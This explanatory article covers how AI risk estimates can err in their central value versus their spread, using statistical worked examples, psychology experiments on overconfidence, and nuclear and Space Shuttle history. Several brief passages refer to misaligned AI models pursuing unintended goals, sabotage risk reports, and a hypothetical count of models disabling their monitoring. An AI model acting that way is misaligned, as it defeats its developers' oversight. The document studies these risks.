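# Optimism and underestimated uncertainty in AI risk estimates

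## What the central value and the spread of a risk estimate mean

An AI risk estimate is a judgement of how likely an AI system is to cause some harm, or how much harm to expect from it. Developers, regulators and researchers use such estimates to decide whether to train, release or restrict a system. Every estimate has a central value, the single number that sums it up, and a spread, the range of values around it that the assessor considers plausible. An assessor can get one right and the other wrong.

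Two imaginary assessors, Ruth and Omar, study the same AI agent, and both put the chance of a serious failure in any one run at 1%. Ruth is sure of her figure because earlier agents of the same kind failed in 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and she sees nothing important that is new in this one. Omar thinks the agent's redesign matters. He gives a nine in ten chance that the new agent never fails in this way, and a one in ten chance that the redesign introduced a flaw that makes it fail in 10% of runs. His estimate is also 1% (0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10%).

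The central estimate in both cases is the mean, or first moment, which is the average of the values the assessor thinks possible, each weighted by its probability. The median is the value with half of the probability on either side. Ruth's median is 1%, but Omar's is zero, because he gives zero a 90% probability. The usual measure of spread is the variance, or second moment, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For Omar, zero lies 1 percentage point below the mean and 10% lies 9 points above it, so the variance is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 3 percentage points. Ruth's standard deviation is about 0.03 points, which is the sampling error from 100,000 runs.

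People more often state spread as an interval. A 90% interval is a range that the assessor thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Ruth's runs from about 0.95% to 1.05%, and Omar's from zero to 10%. The choice of interval matters a good deal for lopsided beliefs like Omar's, because a 50% interval would contain only zero and would not reflect the flaw.

If Omar reported only his median, which is zero, a regulator would conclude that the agent cannot fail. The decision analyst Ronald Howard took up this problem for nuclear power plants in *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988). He treats doubt about a probability as doubt about a "definitive" number, the one you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. For Omar that number is either zero or 10%. Howard argues that consistency requires using the mean of the possible numbers as the probability of a single event, and that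 using the median, as some had suggested, is a mistake.

### Optimism, overprecision and calibration

Optimism is expecting less harm than the evidence or the outcomes warrant, which is an error in the central value. Overprecision is giving a narrower range than one's knowledge warrants, which is an error in the spread. The distinction comes from psychology, where Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using the word "overconfidence" for different things. In their model of people guessing their own quiz scores, a person overestimates if the mean of their belief is above the true score, and is overprecise if the variance of their belief is too low. Optimism about a hazard is overestimation of the chance of coming through safely.

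A person can be overprecise without being optimistic. In *Overconfidence and the Political and Financial Behavior of a Representative Sample*, Bosch-Rosa, Kassner and Ahrens (2021) point out that someone may be right on average and still underestimate how much outcomes can vary. They asked 805 people in Germany in what year historical events happened, such as the capture of Saddam Hussein, and then how many years off their answer might be. On each of the seven questions, people were on average further off than they expected.

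People are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so their 90% intervals should contain the true value nine times in ten. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review, people's 90% intervals contained it less than half the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, describe the error as putting too much probability near a favoured answer. Some of the effect may come from people misunderstanding the question, though. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave practically identical ranges whether they were asked for 90% or 50% intervals, which suggests that many did not understand what an interval was.

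When a question has only two possible answers, a single confidence rating can't be used to separate overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy give the example of a quiz that asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of having picked the right answer both overestimates their performance and is overprecise about their knowledge. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a single probability of an AI catastrophe that is too low may have expected too little harm or been too sure of a reasonable view. Distinguishing these explanations requires asking the forecaster for a range as well.

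### Three kinds of spread

Spread can also refer to different things, one of which is variation in the harm itself. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Kaplan and Garrick, who worked on nuclear safety, defined a risk by the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An analyst can use the answers to draw a curve that gives the probability of at least a given level of damage. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. A one in a million chance of a million deaths has the same mean as one certain death. Even an assessor who knew the exact curve would not know which outcome would occur.

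Uncertainty about a probability is uncertainty about where the curve lies. Kaplan and Garrick imagine taking the same course of action many times and counting how often each scenario occurs. Since nobody has done this, the assessor holds a distribution over what the count would be, which they call "probability of frequency". Their single curve becomes a family of curves, so a reader can be, say, 90% confident that damage of a given size happens no more often than a stated rate. Omar's doubt is of this kind. In a blog post, Cook gives the example of a coin that has come up heads 20 times in a row. Someone certain that the coin is fair should still put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%, but anyone less certain should begin to suspect that the coin is biased. Unlike variation in the harm, uncertainty about a probability shrinks as evidence comes in.

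Disagreement is the difference between the central estimates of different people. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it wasn't. Kaplan and Garrick argue that two rational people with the same evidence must assess a risk identically, and that disagreement therefore comes from differences in knowledge. This is an ideal, since people who have read the same papers do weigh them differently.

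Disagreement between assessors can be a very poor measure of how unsure they are. Suppose nine assessors are certain that the agent never fails and a tenth is certain that it fails in 10% of runs. Their pooled answers have a mean of 1% and a variance of 9, the same as Omar's, but none of the ten has expressed any doubt. Ten copies of Omar would agree perfectly, though each would be very unsure.

### Why spread matters when the mean is right

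Ruth and Omar should act alike for a single run. Howard argues that any decision someone must make without further information depends only on the mean, and Ruth's and Omar's means are equal.

The difference appears when the agent runs more than once. Suppose it will run 100 times, and that for a given agent the runs fail independently. By Ruth's figures, each run has a 0.99 chance of finishing without failure, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. By Omar's, the agent can fail only if it has a flaw, which has a one in ten chance. If it does have the flaw, at least one failure is almost certain, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ is above 0.9999, so the overall chance of at least one failure is about 10%.

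So Omar, the less certain assessor, is much less worried about seeing any failure. But both expect one failure on average. Omar's average comes from a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of around ten. The chance of five or more failures is about 0.3% by Ruth's figures and nearly 10% by Omar's. If Omar is right, Ruth overstates the chance of at least one failure about sixfold and understates the chance of five or more nearly thirtyfold. Overprecision about a correct mean can therefore make a person too worried or too relaxed, depending on which outcome they care about.

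Howard gives the general rule that the chance of a given number of failures in n runs depends on the first n moments of the belief. With two runs, the chance that both fail is the mean squared plus the variance, which is one in 10,000 for Ruth (ignoring her tiny variance) and one in 1,000 for Omar.

A record of single runs would not show who was right. Suppose there are 1,000 new agents, of which 100 have Omar's flaw. If each runs once, about ten fail, and Ruth's 1% looks well calibrated. If each runs 100 times, her figures imply that about 634 will fail at least once, but only about 100 do.

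Spread also governs how much an assessor learns. Let the agent complete 30 runs without failure. Ruth adds them to her 100,000 and still says 1%. For Omar, a flawed agent would have got through 30 runs with probability 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, and a sound agent would certainly have done so. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, the chance of a flaw is now

(0.1 × 0.042) ÷ (0.1 × 0.042 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.0047.

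Multiplying that by the 10% failure rate gives about a 0.05% chance that the next run fails, a twentieth of what it was. If the first run had failed, Omar's estimate would have risen from 1% to 10%, because only a flawed agent can fail, and Ruth's would have barely changed. Howard works through a similar nuclear example in which the failure of one plant in a low-risk group significantly raises the probability that a second will fail.

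Thirty test runs would be almost useless to Ruth because no likely result would change her mind. For the same reason, an assessor who underestimates their uncertainty will see little point in testing.

Assessors of real AI systems also reason from clean runs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's account of its model Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions (roughly, actions in pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) was very low. Its reviewers were more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is weaker evidence when a flaw would rarely cause a failure. If Omar's flaw caused a failure in one run in 1,000, a flawed agent would complete 30 runs without failing 97% of the time, so a clean record would give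 him almost no evidence that the flaw was absent.

### Where such estimates appear

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers of the most capable AI systems might do the same. A case has objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the arguments hold. In the paper's sketch, one objective treats a system as unacceptable if its yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. The paper also proposes that developers explain how confident they are in each claim, so that uncertainty is stated separately from the threshold.

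A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk its AI systems pose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the name because they were describing the level of risk they saw, not arguing that it met a preset level. They rated the risk that a misaligned model would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible", and stated separately that they were "moderately confident" the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own safety rules. The ratings are verbal, and a single rating can mix the central value with the spread. In 2026, for example, Anthropic moved one rating from "very low" to "low" because its uncertainty had grown.

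Expert surveys ask many researchers the same questions, such as how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction. Each respondent usually gives one percentage, and the organisers publish the median or mean. The spread of the answers shows how much respondents disagree, not how unsure each of them is. Ruth and Omar would give the same percentage, even though one is less sure than the other.

Low estimates of AI risk may come with too little spread. Part of any such link would not reflect bias, because a probability near zero leaves little room below it. A joint bias would mean that optimism and overprecision occur together more often than chance and this arithmetic would produce. It is not safe to assume such a bias, because although Moore and Healy observe that researchers routinely assumed the forms of overconfidence had the same psychological causes, in their own theory overprecision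 reduces the size of overestimation.

A low estimate also doesn't show that the person who made it was optimistic. People often overestimate rare dangers, and Moore and Healy list studies in which people overestimated their risk of getting cancer, being injured in a terrorist attack and dying within the year. Ruth may be right about the agent, and if the redesign changed nothing, 100,000 runs justify her narrow range too. To show that she is biased, a critic would need a series of outcomes that would be very unlikely if her figures were right, or evidence about the redesign that she had and ignored.

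## When low estimates have narrow ranges for arithmetical reasons

Low estimates tend to have narrow ranges even when nobody is biased, because a probability cannot go below zero. The simplest case is a single event, scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If its probability is p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. An assessor who lowers p from 10% to 1% therefore lowers the variance about ninefold, whether or not they have new evidence.

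Uncertainty about a probability behaves in the same way. Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown failure rate with a beta distribution, a family of curves that run from 0 to 1. The curve is set by its mean, m, and a weight, n, which is roughly the amount of evidence behind the belief, counted in past runs. The variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 1). Suppose two assessors each have evidence equivalent to 50 runs, but the first has a mean of 1% and the second has a mean of 10%. Their standard deviations are 1.4 and 4.2 percentage points. The second assessor's range is three times as wide, although both beliefs rest on the same amount of evidence.

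The formula also shows how much more certain Ruth was than Omar. Both had a mean of 1%, but Ruth's belief was worth 100,000 runs. Omar thought only two rates were possible, so his belief was not a beta distribution, but a beta distribution with the same mean and the same standard deviation, 3 points, would be worth ten runs.

For any belief about a bounded quantity, the mean limits the spread. If x must lie between a and b, then (b − x)(x − a) is never negative, so its average isn't either. That average equals (b − m)(m − a) minus the variance, where m is the mean of x, so the variance cannot exceed (b − m)(m − a). For a probability with a mean of 1%, the largest possible standard deviation is about 10 points, and at 10% it is 30 points. A belief reaches the limit only when all of its weight is on the two ends. Omar's belief did, so nobody who rules out failure rates above 10% and has a mean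 of 1% could be less certain than he was.

### How the choice of scale can reverse the result

If the two assessors with 50 runs each state their beliefs in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the one with the lower mean now has the wider range. Forecasters often use this scale for small probabilities because it treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 9%.

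| Measure of spread (beliefs worth 50 runs) | Mean of 1% | Mean of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in percentage points | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Standard deviation divided by the mean | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| Standard deviation in log-odds | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Variance divided by m(1 − m) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The reversal happens because 50 runs can barely distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, and those rates are almost the same in percentage points but far apart in log-odds. A researcher who surveyed many such assessors could report that people with low estimates are too sure of themselves or unusually doubtful, depending only on the scale.

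The same problem has arisen in ecology. Ecologists had reported that the number of bird species in Catalonia rises and then falls as the land's elevation becomes more varied, and they developed a theory to explain the fall. Pellett and Valbuena (2025), in *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, traced the pattern to the measures of variation, which depended on average elevation, which in turn has a hump-shaped relationship with the number of species. Once they removed the dependence, the number of species rose steadily with variation. For a scale from a to b with mean m, their correction divides the variance by (b − m)(m − a), which for a probability gives the last row of the table. For a beta belief the result is 1/(n + 1), so it depends only on the weight of evidence, n.

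*Understanding variability*, a paper on comparing how much two groups vary, suggests a more familiar correction, dividing the standard deviation by the mean. This works when the standard deviation rises in proportion to the mean. Pellett and Valbuena show that it overcorrects when a quantity has a lower limit, and the second row of the table has the same problem.

Even the better corrections can fail on real data. Psychologists had found that neurotic people's negative moods vary more, with an average correlation of 0.28 between neuroticism and variability. When they divided each person's standard deviation by the largest one possible at that person's mean, the correlation fell to 0.05, which suggested that the original finding was mostly an artefact. Wenzel, Ringwald and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability at High Levels*. They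 report that the correction failed to remove the dependence on the mean in about half of the datasets that earlier work had examined, and reversed it in about a third. Near the end of a scale, the correction can turn a tiny standard deviation into a large one.

Wenzel and colleagues preferred to change what they measured, from negative mood to the balance of positive over negative mood. Most people report little negative mood, so their answers cluster near zero, and the correlation between the mean and standard deviation of negative mood was 0.59 across 14 datasets. For the balance, which sits further from the ends of its scale, the correlation was −0.27. Researchers who study risk estimates could similarly ask about quantities whose likely values are far from 0 and 100%.

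### How a narrow range can lower the mean

The spread can also affect the mean when a belief is lopsided, as beliefs about small risks usually are, because there is far more room above the central value than below it. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Its mean is the median × exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm.

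Take an assessor whose median for some risk is 0.1%. If σ is 2.3, they think there is about a two in three chance that the true value is within a factor of ten of the median, and their mean is about 1.4%. If σ is 1.15, the corresponding factor is about three, and the mean is only 0.19%. (A lognormal has no upper limit, so it only approximates a belief about a probability. Counting every value above 100% as 100% would lower the 1.4% to about 1.2%.)

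An assessor whose median is sound but who halves the σ that the evidence warrants will therefore underestimate expected harm by a factor of six or seven. The estimate is both optimistic and overprecise, but one mistake caused both errors, so it would not show a joint bias.

The effect also depends on which number the assessor starts from. Someone who takes a mean of 1.4% from past failures and then gives too narrow a range will keep the mean and raise the median from 0.1% to about 0.7%, so their overprecision does not make them optimistic. It would help to know whether people who estimate AI risk start from something like a mean or something like a median, because overprecision can cause optimism in this way only in those who start from a median.

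### An estimate of AI risk that turns on the average used

Multiplying several uncertain probabilities also creates a gap between the mean and the median. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates relied on this gap to argue that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is lower than most people in the field believe. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker whose own central estimate was 15%.

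Bates used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe happens only if every step in a series does. The survey asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each step was, given the ones before. On average, they gave 97.2% for strong incentives to build and use general AI systems, 72.8% for safe systems being much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and 62.5% for nobody deliberately giving the AI a catastrophic task. The remaining averages were 85.1% for the AI gaining the means to do great damage, 57.0% for this growing until humanity loses control permanently, and 87.2% for that outcome being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%.

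Bates then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each by picking one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplying the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. One low answer keeps the product low because no other answer can exceed 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the result at 1.3%.

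The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts the forecasts to odds, averages their logarithms and converts the result back to a probability. Commenters objected that this is not the probability of a catastrophe. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the synthetic forecasts is about 9.7%.

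Omar's belief shows how badly the geometric mean can fail here. He thinks the failure rate could be zero, so the geometric mean of his odds is zero. But he should use his mean of 1% when betting, as Howard argued.

The geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool different people's forecasts of the same event, and its defenders cite tests in which it predicted better than the ordinary mean. But someone who treats the synthetic forecasts as possible worlds, as the essay does, should weight each world's risk by its probability and add them up. Bates emphasizes the distribution more than the 1.6%, because funders would want different strategies in a low-risk world and a high-risk one. That argument still holds when the risks are averaged this way, but it gives no reason to lower the overall probability.

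Because the simulation drew each step independently, it also could not have shown that uncertainty lowers the mean. The mean of a product of independent steps is the product of their means, however wide the spread. Independent draws can, however, break up patterns in people's answers. Suppose one person gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the mean of the products is 2.6%. The survey contained a milder version of this pattern. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gave a mean of about 17%, compared with just under 10% after mixing.

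The results are also a poor guide to how unsure each respondent was. Bates deliberately asked for single percentages, and some respondents explained that one number could not express their view. The width of the final distribution therefore comes from disagreement between respondents, and it doesn't show whether those with low estimates underestimated their own uncertainty.

### What a fair test of joint bias would need

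To test for optimism and overprecision, a researcher would need people to give both a central estimate and a range on questions whose answers later became known. The researcher would then divide each error, meaning the actual harm minus the estimate, by the stated standard deviation to get a standardised error. If the harm turns out to be 6 points above an estimate with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standardised error is 2. Over many questions, an unbiased assessor with accurate ranges has standardised errors with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. A mean above zero suggests optimism, and a variance above 1 suggests overprecision.

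Optimism and underestimated uncertainty are easy to confuse. Suppose an assessor's ranges have the right width but the estimates are one standard deviation too low on average. The squared standardised errors will average 2 instead of 1, so a researcher who looked only at the squares would conclude that the ranges were too narrow. Measuring the variance of the standardised errors around their mean avoids this mistake. Dividing errors by the assessor's standard deviation can also make optimism appear linked to narrow ranges when it isn't. If two assessors both underestimate the harm by 2 points, and their standard deviations are 1 point and 2 points, their standardised errors are 2 and 1. The assessor with the narrower range appears more optimistic, so the researcher should also measure optimism in the original units.

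The outcomes must be informative about spread, so Ruth and Omar need batches of runs rather than single runs. Over batches of 100 runs from many similar agents, the number of failures per batch has a variance of about 1 by Ruth's figures and 9.9 by Omar's.

Because the choice of scale can reverse a correlation, the researcher should state the scale before seeing the data, and preferably report the result on more than one. The researcher should then compare the correlation with the one unbiased assessors would produce, which is not zero. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 5%, and many assessors, who initially consider every rate equally likely, each watch a different 50 runs. About 8% of them will see no failures. Reasoning correctly from what they saw, they will estimate a rate of about 1.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Assessors who see five failures will estimate 11.5%,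 with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The first group's estimates are too low and their ranges are less than half as wide as the second group's, but only because of the runs they happened to see. A researcher can simulate assessors like these for the questions in the study, and check whether the correlation in the real answers is stronger than in the simulated ones.

Judging each person's range by the spread of the whole group's beliefs would also be a mistake. Huisman, van der Sar and Zwinkels (2011), in *Volatility, Investor Uncertainty, and Dispersion*, surveyed clients of a Dutch bank about the future level of a stock index. They show that the variance of a group's pooled belief equals the average of its members' own variances plus the variance of their means. Individuals therefore look overconfident beside the pool "almost per definition". For the two assessors with means of 1% and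 10%, the pooled standard deviation is 5.5 points. By that standard, the lower assessor's range looks about four times too narrow and the higher assessor's only 1.3 times. This difference would look like a joint bias even though both ranges suit the evidence.

### What remains when there are no outcomes

Catastrophes provide almost none of the data that this test requires. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast, and the absence of extinction is weak evidence. The chance of a century without a catastrophe is 90% if the yearly risk is 0.1% and 37% if it is 1%, so such a century would favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to one. AI systems would also have changed so much over the century that the early years would provide little evidence about the later ones. The threshold of one in ten million a year in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues is even harder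 to test. Developers would need about 30 million system-years without such an event to support it at 95% confidence from experience alone.

Researchers can still check whether a range fits the evidence behind it. Rearranging the beta formula gives n = m(1 − m)/s² − 1, where s is the standard deviation. Someone who puts a risk at 1% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points is as confident as if they had watched about 9,900 comparable runs. If they have seen only 200, they should be able to explain the rest of their confidence, which may have a good basis, such as a physical limit on what the system can do.

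Another check is whether a stated range is consistent with the assessor's other estimates. An assessor who gives a 1% chance of failure in one run can also estimate the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs. If the runs are independent for any given agent, an answer of 63% implies almost no doubt about the failure rate, as with Ruth, and a wide stated range would contradict it. Omar's answer of 10% implies a great deal of doubt.

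The survey by Bates allows a rougher comparison, since respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, fairly close to the 18.7% from the six steps. For the 14 respondents who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6% respectively. Both comparisons use group averages, which can hide contradictions in individuals' answers, and even consistent estimates can be wrong.

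Intermediate questions come closest to testing whether people who expect few problems also leave too little room for surprises. A forecaster could give a range for how many of the next 1,000 trials will end with a model disabling its monitoring, or for how many serious security flaws outside testers will find before release. These questions resolve within months, and their answers can be far enough from zero for the ranges to vary in width. Forecasters' records on other subjects already provide some evidence about whether optimists underestimate surprises. But a person may judge common failures well and still misjudge a catastrophe, especially one that would come about in a way none of the trials covered.

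## How leaving out failure paths lowers both the estimate and its spread

A forecaster who overlooks a way for things to go badly wrong will usually expect too little harm and give too narrow a range. If Omar had not thought of the possible flaw in the agent's redesign, he would have put its failure rate at zero instead of 1%, and been certain of it.

More generally, suppose that events take their ordinary course with probability 1 − q, in which case the harm has mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. With probability q they take a second branch, where the harm has mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁. For the two branches together,

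mean = (1 − q)m₀ + qm₁

variance = (1 − q)s₀² + qs₁² + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

The first two terms of the variance add up to the average variance within the branches. The third comes from not knowing which branch will occur, and it grows with the square of the distance between the two means.

Suppose there is a 95% chance of ordinary harm, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 in any unit, and a 5% chance of a disaster, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. The overall mean is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5. The variance is 23.75 + 500 + 46,554.75, or about 47,079, so the standard deviation is about 217. A forecaster who leaves out the disaster will report a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Both figures are far too low, even though the forecaster described ordinary harm correctly and has no separate tendency to understate uncertainty.

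The gap between the branches accounts for 99% of the variance, so it matters little how precisely the forecaster could have described the disaster. Giving the disaster too little weight also lowers the mean and standard deviation, but by less than leaving it out. At 1% instead of 5%, the mean is 19.9 and the standard deviation is 99.

Answers to some common survey questions would not reveal the omission. If both branches follow bell curves, leaving out the disaster only lowers the median from 10.3 to 10 and shifts the 80% interval from 3.7–18.1 to 3.6–16.4.

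Over many such forecasts, a test based on standardised errors would show both optimism and overprecision, because one case in twenty ends in a disaster about 198 of the forecaster's standard deviations above the estimate. The other nineteen cases would help to identify the cause, because a forecaster who only left out the disaster would look well calibrated in them, while one who habitually gives narrow ranges would be too precise in those cases as well.

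### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches. Their tree of reasons a car might fail to start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some college students saw the whole tree, and others saw a version without three of the named branches. They all estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

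The 93 students who saw the whole tree gave "all other problems" 7.8% and the starting system, ignition and mischief a combined 39%. Without those three branches, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same psychologists, reports this result, as well as results for a second incomplete tree and for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

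| Who saw an incomplete tree | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had | Part of the missing share that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, first version | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students, second version | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics, first version | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing share as students who saw the same version, though the groups were small.

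Because these shares always add up to 100%, they can't show whether an incomplete tree made the car seem more reliable. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree gave a lower overall chance that the car would fail to start than people who saw the whole tree. This matches the lower central estimate that the formulas predict. The experiments didn't measure ranges, so the narrower spread remains an inference from the arithmetic.

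There are three possible explanations for why so little probability moved. People may find it harder to think of causes the tree doesn't show (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs and count a missing one under a branch they can see (ambiguity). Or they may reasonably trust whoever drew the tree to have listed the main causes (credibility). Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three by varying how credible the cover story was and separately observing how people generated and sorted causes. They found that availability and ambiguity both contributed, but could trace none of the effect to credibility.

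Another possibility is that people drift towards giving every branch the same probability. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2017) cites research by Fox and Clemen in which people judging n possibilities gave each a probability closer to 1/n when they knew less about the subject. Cutting seven branches to four raises an equal share from 14% to 25%, so people would tend to give the remaining branches higher probabilities even if nobody forgot the missing ones. This would also explain Fischhoff and colleagues' finding that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. If the same thing happens with AI risk, a longer list of paths to catastrophe will raise people's estimates partly because it is longer.

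### Forecasting from a plan

People can also leave out failure paths by imagining their own plans going well. The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will finish on time, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The 33 who finished before the records ended had predicted an average of 34 days but took an average of 56.

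The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. Nearly all of them should have finished by a sound worst-case date, but only 49% did. So their central predictions were too early, and their worst cases were far too mild. The errors were also lopsided, as in the disaster example. Many students finished their theses within five or ten days of the prediction and some finished very late, but almost none finished early.

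In another study, 78 students thought aloud as they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. In the 67 usable recordings, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about problems that might arise and 1% about past problems. On average they were 84% sure of finishing on time, but 44% did. It is plausible that thinking about their plans kept them from thinking about delays. Buehler and colleagues found no relation between what the students thought about and how accurate their predictions were, but so few students mentioned problems that the study could hardly have detected a relation.

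An experiment with 123 students gives better evidence about cause. Each had to complete a computer assignment that required about an hour of work. Students given no special instructions predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Asking students to recall when they had finished past assignments made little difference. But when students also had to describe how the new assignment could follow the same pattern, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

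Their typical error was still about two days, the same as everyone else's. The exercise had corrected the average without revealing whose work would run late, so each student still needed a wide range.

People may also leave out delays because they would rather not think about them. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people enjoy expecting an easy task, and finds that paying them for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them for fast completion increases it.

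### Listing what one does not know

If people are too confident because they neglect possibilities, reminding them of what they don't know should reduce their overconfidence. Walters and colleagues first asked 134 students to answer general knowledge questions and give reasons for their confidence. The students then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far each reason concerned something unknown. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 3.8 percentage points less overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus the percentage of answers that were right. Less confident people may have just mentioned more unknowns, so the next two studies were experiments.

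In one experiment, 254 students answered eight questions with four options each. The group that answered without help was overconfident by 23.5 points. A second group first wrote down two missing facts that would have helped, such as what kind of car a Mazda CX-5 is, and was overconfident by 15.5 points. A third group used an older remedy, giving reasons for an answer they had rejected, and was overconfident by 17.2 points.

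In the other experiment, 250 adults answered ten two-option questions without help and then ten with one of the remedies. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, and arguing for the other answer reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4, although the difference between the two improvements could have been chance. On topics where people had been overconfident, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8, but it had little effect on other topics. This is encouraging because a remedy that lowered confidence on every topic would make careful people too unsure. However, the evidence that the effect differed between topics was marginal (p = 0.063).

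Walters and colleagues did not test the method on ranges for quantities, so it may not reduce overprecision. They also point out that a prompt only helps people who could recognise the gap. It might remind an analyst to ask whether a country has enriched uranium, but only if the analyst already knows that nuclear weapons require it. For a new kind of AI failure, there may be nobody who knows enough for a prompt to help.

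### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants, may have underestimated both the risk and its uncertainty. It put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three meltdowns worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Two of them followed paths the study had left out. Poor control-room instruments contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions of a kind analysts did not model at the time.

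Official reviewers in 1978, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, were "certain" that the study's error bands were too narrow. But they blamed thin data and poor statistics, among other things, so missing accident paths explain the low estimate better than they explain the narrow bands. Three accidents are also a small sample, and two of them happened outside the United States.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, found a much larger error at NASA. According to his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, management put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121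 had failed.

NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record rules out management's estimate but doesn't establish the engineers' estimate, because two losses are compatible with any constant risk per mission between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19.

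Even the engineers may have been optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because NASA addressed the main dangers only after accidents had revealed them. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, there would still have been about a one in eight chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger was lost without an accident.

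Missing failure paths explain only part of management's error, because managers also gave far too little weight to a path they knew about. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Feynman describes how managers treated the success of those flights as evidence of safety, and claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail.

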